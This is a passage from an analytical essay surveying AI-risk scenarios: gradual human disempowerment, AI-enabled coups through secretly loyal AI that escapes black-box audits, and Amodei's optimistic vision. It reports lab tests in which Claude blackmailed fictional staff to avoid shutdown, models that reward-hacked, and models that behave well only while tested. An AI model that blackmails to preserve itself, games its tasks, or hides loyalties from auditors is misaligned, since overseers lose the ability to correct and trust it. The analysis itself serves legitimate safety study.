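In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions keep running but stop serving people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's they break down. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply supports the claim that a collapse would spread, but not that people could never recover from it, since the world recovered from the pandemic.

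### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down.

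Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe is happening, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could therefore change its course before the technology has had much effect. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the AI that people expect become strong enough to redirect its development. People also organise against new technology, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did when they fought for limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline seem unlikely to him. The European Union, for instance, has strong job protections, and the Chinese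 Communist Party tightly controls the economy.

He is right that opposition achieves very little in these accounts. The riots in Kasirzadeh's scenario only deepen the crisis. His argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the decline would stop. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and policing to make it much harder.

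The timing of resistance matters a lot, because a general strike in the illustrative economy above would be devastating at the start but only a nuisance by the end. Jedlička thinks it is very hard to predict when a social upheaval would happen. Some people are already protesting, including by hunger strikes against the development of more advanced AI, but he acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading.

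### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Readers of Critch's essay asked why the companies in his scenario would harm their own shareholders. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything and trade with the other automated firms, but it would have a reason to preserve the oxygen its shareholders need. If the companies use up the oxygen anyway, either their AI has stopped serving the owners, which is ordinary misalignment, or the owners and their AI systems have failed to reach a bargain that would suit them all.

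Such bargains can fail. When a company drains a river, its shareholders get all of the profit but bear only a small part of the damage, so each group of shareholders may want its own company to continue. Governments usually step in, and voters can demand that they do. Critch and Christiano both answer that a country that restrains its companies will fall behind countries that don't.

Ownership may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison only partly supports their case or reassures their critics, because the entrepreneurs were also people and needed workers.

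Aligned AI advisers would make a larger difference. Christiano's investors would learn that their money was achieving nothing, and voters would hear early that they were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they maintain that aligning each system with its user isn't enough. An honest adviser might tell a company that full automation is bad for humanity and also the only way for that company to stay in business. Everyone could then see where things were heading, but no single person or company could stop it.

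The objection works better against extinction than against a loss of influence. People with votes and honest advisers have an obvious reason to agree on limits if they are running out of water, but less reason to fight over who makes the decisions if they live comfortably. Critch's ending therefore depends more on misaligned AI than his emphasis on competition suggests, while the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without misaligned AI.

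### Early evidence from the job market

The mechanism begins with AI replacing human labour, and economists have started to look for signs of this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

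Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap, which was 15% a year earlier, comes mainly from reduced hiring. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

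Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. Their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), notes that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before generative AI.

Evidence from other countries is weaker still. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe, but that researchers there found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in August 2026 that young people's job prospects had started to worsen before chatbots arrived. In Canada, employment grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025 in jobs with high and low exposure to AI, although more slowly for younger workers.

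Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes more cautiously that studies can't yet determine the overall effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of the technology.

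There is little sign so far that economies need people less. This is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. Their account is therefore hard to test early, since healthy job figures fit it about as well as they fit the view that slow adoption is a reason for calm. The fall in hiring of young people could still matter later, because if firms stop training beginners, they will have fewer experienced people to choose instead of AI.

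### Dates, thresholds and governments that don't act

The slow versions of the production web begin "someday", and Kulveit and colleagues give no dates for their own account. They do quote a 2024 estimate from Critch, who put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Such an estimate can be proved wrong once the dates have passed, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the process while they could still stop it.

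That would take a threshold, and nobody has supplied one. Kasirzadeh leaves the evaluation of critical thresholds to later work. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among their open research questions. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would be useful, but a government wouldn't know what level should alarm it. In the tax example, nothing special happens when the share of revenue from wages drops below half or a fifth.

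The point of no return is just as unclear. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano said that people eventually couldn't undo the changes because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, wouldn't want them to. This describes the world after the point has passed, and it assumes that the AI systems would resist a reversal. If they do as their owners ask, people's dependence on them and fear of falling behind other countries would make a reversal very hard, but not impossible.

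Competition explains why a small country might not act alone, but it is a weaker explanation for why the United States and China would not act, since they could remove much of the pressure by agreeing on common limits. Their leaders would also have selfish reasons to try, since they would lose power along with everyone else. None of these accounts describes such an attempt by the two governments and explains why it fails.

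## A small group uses AI to seize power

A government that replaces its soldiers and police with AI no longer has to worry about them refusing an order. In the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this can happen without anyone planning it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider who might take advantage of it, and worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

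Taking over a country has always required cooperation. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and enough other people have to keep working. Even dictators depend on these people, any of whom may refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI could do all these jobs, it would remove this check, and one person could stage a coup without persuading anyone else.

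They have in mind AI that beats top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and a great deal of it. The largest AI company might have enough chips in 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used its chips as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

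copies, all working around the clock. The range is enormous, but even a million is far more help than any plotter has ever had.

### How coups succeed without AI

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with very few plotters. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small coups still depended on many people, because the rest of the army had to stand aside.

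Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, draws on Naunihal Singh's finding that military units look for visible signs of who is in control and who has support. Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable. AI could help them do this even if the soldiers are still human. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a few officers take over an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone that the coup already has broad support.

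Elections and constitutions give limited protection once an army turns against the government. In Chile, Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, but the military overthrew him six months later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that he could do little to stop the military from defecting. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but military robots would have this loyalty only if someone trained them to have it.

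### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to obey orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators judge whether those instructions are legal. If robots replace the operators, the robots will have to make that judgement. A robot trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, may carry out an illegal order.

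An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while really working for somebody else. Anyone installing one in a leading model today would have to do a lot of technical work, and their colleagues would probably notice. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could have it install the loyalty, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and in April 2025 nothing required them to tell the public what those models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern their internal use of AI, describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power. Employees might object, but executives have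 wide authority over their companies and can cite security or productivity to justify the arrangement.

### Project Prometheus

All three risk factors appear in a short story in the Forethought report. In 2030 the American government merges advanced AI development into Project Prometheus and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

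As superintelligence approaches, Reeves starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which only he can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation passes the loyalty on. The military tests the systems rigorously but finds nothing, because no outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. Soon it is using drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override the robots.

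Reeves acts out of fear, but ambition would have led to the same outcome. That outcome depends on one project being far ahead of everyone else and supplying most of the military's AI. Nobody in the story asks why the project's human researchers have disappeared, and Congress and the courts play no part. The story ends with Reeves's announcement, before anyone has had a chance to resist his rule.

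A head of state might be able to seize power gradually. In another of the report's scenarios, a leader puts all advanced AI under a new agency, wins elections by landslides with its help, and eventually uses emergency powers to dissolve the legislature. Many of the early steps could be legal. Governments have powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. The committee that holds power in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending also gains it mostly without breaking the law.

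### Rival companies and governments

No real company has a lead like that of Project Prometheus. The AI Futures Project estimated the gap between the top American companies at two months or less. But a short lead could matter more once AI does the research. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months of fully automated research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At nine times the usual speed, a two-month lead would equal about 18 months of ordinary progress.

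The other 60% of the estimate covers slower outcomes. A rival two months behind would also soon get the same acceleration, so the leader would have to act quickly or find a way to hold rivals back, such as sabotage, buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions. A government could also remove the competition by merging the companies, as happens in the Prometheus story.

Governments are a serious obstacle to a company chief trying to seize power. Davidson and colleagues point out that antitrust cases take years and that a rich company can delay new laws, but governments also have faster tools. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, recalls that in June the American government used an export-control order to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls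 on 30 June.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, also published by Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes through a company leader make up only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading company. These figures are largely gut estimates, and Hadshar notes in *New 80k problem profile* that researchers disagree about whether to worry more about company chiefs or heads of state. The June order supports nonplus's ranking, since a government that can switch off a company's best models overnight can stop an ambitious executive, but an ambitious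 president would have the same power.

### Resistance from the people AI replaces

People inside an organisation can obstruct a plot long before soldiers are involved. In 1973 two senior American justice officials left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third carried out the order the same evening, but the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal. An AI in their position could be built to carry out such an order at once without telling anyone.

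Officials can also resist the technology itself. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Davidson and colleagues expect competition to overcome such resistance, since an army that refuses to automate may lose to one that does. That is plausible in a war or an arms race. Even then, replacing soldiers and officials takes time, and those losing their jobs are well placed to see who will control the machines.

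### Keeping power afterwards

Davidson and colleagues think a ruler with enough AI could be unusually secure. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks such a ruler would come to depend on a few engineers instead. He calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne. A ruler can't judge such technical work, so the engineers could delay a warning or hide a threat unnoticed. Gunitsky assumes AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume it won't.

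Surveillance has limits too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold for flagging people. Suppose 5,000 people are plotting in a country of 50 million adults, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 4,500 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, whose treatment might create new opponents. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more plotters.

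A regime also needs people to make arrests, and Jie (Jason) Lian argues in the Journal of Democracy that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* adds that the most digitally surveilled population in the world still protests in the streets. But the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, according to research by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright summarised in Democracy Digest. Digital tools may partly explain the increase, though the comparison doesn't show how much.

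All this evidence comes from states where people still do most of the enforcing, so it is a poor guide to a state run entirely by machines. It is more relevant to a plotter who acts early, while the army and civil service are only partly automated. Waiting would make power easier to keep, but it would give others more time to discover the plan or catch up.

The rest of the world might also resist. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Davidson and colleagues reply that whoever takes over the country with the best AI might go on to dominate the others. That would require a second large lead, this time over foreign governments.

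### Whether alignment helps

If alignment means that an AI reliably does what its operator wants, then solving alignment makes it easier for people to seize power, because plotters need machines that will follow orders. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that solved alignment would itself give immense power to whoever controls the AI. But developers could use the same techniques to build AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup, whoever asks.

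Failed alignment offers only partial protection against a coup. Few people would attempt one with AI that was obviously misaligned, but if the AI hid its goals, the plotter might succeed at first and then lose power to it. One reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily bring in people to control it. A secretive coup would remove many of the people who might notice that the AI was misaligned.

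Better alignment makes it less likely that AI will take power for itself, but it prevents a human coup only if developers also decide whose orders the AI should refuse.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues want companies to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help stage coups or install secret loyalties. They also want government contracts to include similar rules. But strict rules would block useful work, because lobbying is legal and finding a flaw in software is the first step in repairing it as well as in attacking it. If a rule gets in the way of such work, a leader who wants to remove it has a ready excuse. In a constitutional crisis, an AI might also have to decide which side was breaking the law.

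One proposal for the military is that no single person should be able to direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Important orders might need approval from several officials, which could slow a response in wartime. Another proposal is that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers. This resembles what political scientists call counterbalancing, an old practice in which rulers divide armed power among separate forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that the digital version works only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Two suppliers would give little protection if both had used the same company's AI to design their systems.

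Independent auditors would look for secret loyalties, but they would need to see the training data and the inside of the model, which companies may want to keep confidential. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors who could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with its training data succeeded. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found a similar result with the first test models built to have secret loyalties.

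Companies would also have to guard against their own executives. Several people would review code, separate human teams would control different stages of development, and companies would log how staff used their most powerful models. This would slow research and keep people in jobs that AI could do. Davidson and colleagues would want powerful AI shared among many institutions, at the risk that some misuse it.

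They believe such measures could reduce the risk "to very low levels", although they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They mainly answer that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so removing the opportunity would prevent many attempts. This is reasonable, but they make no claim and offer no evidence about how common such people are among potential plotters.

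### How large a lead, and who would notice

The report doesn't say how large a lead a plotter would need. Davidson's four-month example shows how quickly a gap could grow, but it doesn't show how likely a lead equal to three years of ordinary AI progress would be to defeat an army. The lead needed also depends on the defenders, because a lead that would overwhelm an army with many automated weapons and shared software flaws might be useless against one that still relied on soldiers.

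How long the lead must last depends on how the group seizes power. Taking control of military AI that is already in use might take little time. But Reeves has to stay ahead while several generations of AI inherit the secret loyalty, the military tests and buys them, and the new equipment reaches the troops. The story gives no dates after 2030, so readers can't tell whether this takes months or years. If it takes years, rivals have much longer to catch up and examine the systems.

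It is also unclear who would raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues give oversight roles to auditors, legislatures and government agencies, but they don't specify which of them would notice that a company was using its chips for secret work, or what that overseer could then do. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can closely examine a leading company, but METR was measuring the speed of research rather than looking for signs of a plot.

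## Machines of Loving Grace: decades of progress in a few years

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could happen if no AI escapes, nobody uses AI to seize power and everything else goes right. He thinks that within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, people could defeat most diseases and lift billions out of poverty. He calls these predictions guesswork, but he makes them detailed because he thinks a concrete vision advances the discussion more than a heavily hedged one.

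Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he finds imprecise. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything a remote worker can do with a computer and can spend days or weeks on a task by itself. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

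In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. AI has since met part of his definition, which includes proving unsolved theorems, but in January 2026 he still thought AI that met all of it was at least a year or two away. Evidence from 2026 can therefore be used to test his assumptions, but not yet his predictions about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

### What more intelligence can't speed up

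Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Borrowing from economics, he asks how much a given task gains from more intelligence, and what limits it once intelligence is plentiful. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

Experiments are one limit, since cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Missing data is another. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Other systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. Laws and habits slow down technologies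 that work, as happened with nuclear power, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

Amodei thinks biology has a lot to gain despite these obstacles. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Discoveries also come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least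 ten times as fast.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money and better students, which helps them make another. Missed opportunities are also much easier to see afterwards.

### A century of biology in a decade

A tenfold speed-up gives Amodei's central prediction:

10 × 5 = 50 and 10 × 10 = 100,

so five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in biology and medicine. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others. But he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten, because many projects can run side by side.

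In this future, doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most genetic diseases. Cancer cases and deaths fall by 95% or more. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts medicine on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Even if AI compressed a century of progress into a few years, reaching 95% would require new treatments that reduce deaths faster than the current trend.

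He also thinks the human lifespan could double to 150. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. He acknowledges that those gains came mostly from preventing premature deaths, often in childhood, whereas another doubling would require slowing ageing. He adds that people might not know within the decade whether the effort had worked.

### What a clinical trial does to the arithmetic

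Amodei attributes slow clinical trials partly to bureaucracy but largely to weak drugs, whose small benefits can be detected only in huge studies. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks his timetable allows for a delay of about one year per drug, from start to finish.

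A current trial shows how far medicine is from that. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Phase III is usually the last and largest test before approval. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI to identify the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

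The trial will give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks each. The clinical trials site MedPath lists the drug's Phase II trial as posted in June 2023, 39 months before the first Phase III dose. Even if all 320 patients had joined on the first day, the time from that posting to the end of Phase III treatment would be

39 + 12 = 51 months,

or more than four years. Recruiting the patients, analysing the results and getting approval will add to that.

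If the drug worked twice as well as the trial's designers assumed, 80 patients might be enough, and recruiting them at the same pace would take a quarter of the time. AI could also help find patients, and regulators could decide faster. But patients would still need the full year of treatment, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts the later benefit. Smaller trials also provide less evidence about safety. If none of 80 patients on a drug has a particular side effect, that side effect could still occur in nearly 4% of people who take the drug.

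The effect on Amodei's prediction depends on how long a discovery takes to be approved. If AI makes ten years' worth of discoveries every year, and each takes *d* years to reach patients, then after *T* years patients will have received 10 × (*T* − *d*) years' worth.

| Delay before approval | Progress that reaches patients in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years' worth | 100 years' worth |
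| 1 year, as Amodei hopes | 40 | 90 |
| 4 years, slightly less than rentosertib's minimum from Phase II on | 10 | 60 |
| 7 years, if the remaining steps add three more | 0 | 30 |

The three extra years in the last row are an illustration, not a forecast for rentosertib. The table leaves out drugs that were already in trials when powerful AI arrived, and it assumes that no discovery has to wait for another. Research on ageing would progress more slowly than the table suggests, because each round of drugs builds on how the previous round affected people over many years.

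If clinical trials delayed treatments as long as they do today, patients would get little or nothing from the compressed century in its first five years. They would still benefit eventually, because trials postpone the benefits without reducing the rate of discovery. Amodei's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong about when the benefits arrive than about whether they do.

### What AI has sped up so far

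AI has already made the early part of drug development faster. Insilico Medicine reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a molecule for further development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. That saves one to three years, but its drug rentosertib will need more than four years to get from Phase II to the end of Phase III. Even if AI chose molecules instantly, the total time for choosing a molecule and running these trials would fall by less than half.

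Rentosertib may also fail, and its Phase II trial was too small to settle much. In the trial, 71 patients in four groups of fewer than 20 took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml among those who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. But the medical news site AJMC gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group of a 116.1 ml fall to a 75.6 ml rise, and reports that the results on quality of life were "largely inconclusive".

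Amodei imagines AI that does a biologist's whole job, designing and running experiments as well as analysing data, rather than just choosing molecules faster. He cites AlphaFold as early evidence. This AI system, whose creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins better than decades of careful physical modelling did, though he admits that it is a narrow tool.

Better ideas alone won't produce Amodei's tenfold speed-up. Insilico Medicine still makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in each of its programmes. If AI suggested ten times as many promising projects, laboratories would have about ten times as many molecules to test, and a backlog would build up unless testing got faster too. The AI would also have to run the experiments, and it would need enough laboratories to run them in.

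### Healthier minds and richer countries

Amodei applies the same tenfold speed-up to neuroscience, where he once worked. He expects cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, through new drugs, better ways to measure and adjust the activity of neurons, and AI coaching. Research on AI may also help, since scientists found a mechanism in artificial networks that others later found in the brains of mice. He thinks conditions that involve the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, will be harder to treat. People could also get help with everyday problems such as a quick temper or poor concentration. He gives no figure like the 95% for cancer, so these predictions would be harder to prove wrong.

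He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on people's decisions and many poor countries suffer from corruption. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some of these benefits would need only a few central decisions, such as releasing mosquitoes that can't carry a disease. His "dream scenario" for the economy is 20% annual growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late 20th century.

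Amodei says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in five to ten years. The sums are

2,000 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 5,000 and 2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 12,400.

China's output per person is roughly $13,000, so sub-Saharan Africa would need a little more than ten years to reach it, even if its population stayed the same. But that population is growing by about 2.5% a year, which would leave output per person below $10,000 after ten years. More importantly, Amodei doesn't explain who would pay for this, or why governments would let AI act as their finance minister. He worries that people who distrust the technology will refuse it and fall further behind, but he expects most of them to adopt it in the end.

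### Who decides, and what replaces wages

Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace or democracy in the way he thinks it will improve health. He proposes an "entente" of democracies that secures the supply chain for AI, keeps chips from its adversaries and builds military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until even its rivals found it better to join. Freer information could then help dissidents inside dictatorships, and AI could make courts more impartial and public services easier to use.

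The essay doesn't say who in the coalition would control the AI or what would happen if China retaliated. *AI 2040* takes almost the opposite route, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the dangers, Amodei (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a halt on authoritarian states, but that denying them chips would give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. That works only if democracies use the time for this purpose, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its lead to go faster.

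In the 2024 essay, Amodei argues that as long as AI does only 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and earn more. He expects AI to do everything cheaply eventually, and thinks the present economic system will then stop making sense. He mentions a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that gives resources to people according to values derived from human ones, but admits that nobody has yet envisioned the replacement well.

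Amodei was more worried in a companion essay from January 2026. He predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also argued that trade between people and AI could break down once AI is thousands of times more productive, because even tiny transaction costs would make people not worth hiring. He suggested progressive taxes, philanthropy and companies continuing to pay staff they no longer need, but described these as ways to gain time. The companion essay says that *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year, but the original mentioned 20% only as a dream scenario for developing countries.

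Amodei worries less about meaning, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who wrote their own essay on AI's benefits, looked for examples of life without scarcity and chose the Victorian upper class, rich start-up founders and the Burning Man festival. These examples show that people can enjoy life without needing to earn money, but not how a whole society would manage, since the Victorians had servants and festival-goers return to their jobs after a week. Rudolf and Florence also point out that people whose needs are met often compete fiercely for status. More wealth can't end that competition, or let two groups both control the same holy site.

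### The alignment that the good future assumes

Everything *Machines of Loving Grace* describes depends on AI being aligned, which the essay assumes. Amodei leaves misaligned AI to a discussion of risks.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote the companion essay to jar people who underestimate what could go wrong. The essay covers AI that turns on people, terrorists and dictators who use AI, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects of rapid progress. For alignment, he relies mainly on training Anthropic's models to follow a written constitution of values and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He adds monitoring and laws that require companies to disclose what they find.

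Amodei's own examples show why this might not be enough. In laboratory tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then behaved as though it were a bad person in other ways too. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, a fix few people would have guessed in advance. Amodei thinks training probably contains a vast number of such traps, and some may become evident only when it is too late. He is optimistic overall, but the methods he describes are still under development, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

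Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the companion essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay would be most useful to people who knew the basics but hadn't thought much about the subject.

### Why good futures are rarer than bad ones

People with very different values agree that extinction or mass suffering would be a disaster. They agree much less about what a good life is, so anyone who describes a good future has to make choices that many readers will reject. Some would welcome a lifespan of 150 or the power to choose their children's genes, while others would find both alarming. There are also many more ways to avoid catastrophe than there are catastrophes people usually worry about. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his essay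 series *Better Futures* (2025) that humanity could survive and still end up far short of what was possible.

The people best placed to write about good futures have reasons not to. Rudolf and Florence observe that AI safety began with people who dreamed of colonising the universe, but that the field's hopes have shrunk as AI has advanced. Researchers who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it, and those who advise governments don't want to sound like science fiction. Amodei had said fairly little about the benefits of AI, partly because praise for AI from an AI company can look like propaganda. Some readers did take his essay for a sales pitch, a charge that EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) rejects. His company stands to profit if people believe him, which is a good reason to check his numbers, but a pure sales pitch probably wouldn't have spent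 so long on what intelligence can't do.

Some recent work avoids the disagreement over values by describing a process instead of a final outcome. In one version, communities live by their own values and anyone can leave. In another, humanity puts off permanent decisions until it understands more. Both are easier to agree on than a finished utopia, but they need someone powerful enough to protect the right to leave or to stop others from making permanent decisions early, and whoever holds that power could abuse it.

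Most scenarios of good futures also skip the transition, the period when AI is already powerful but institutions aren't ready for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* has few actors and almost no sequence of events, so it describes the outcome much better than how to get there. A disaster scenario can start from the present and let one thing go wrong after another, but a hopeful one has to explain why none of those things happened. *AI 2027* ran into this difficulty with its second ending.

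## AI 2040: a US–China agreement that delays superintelligence

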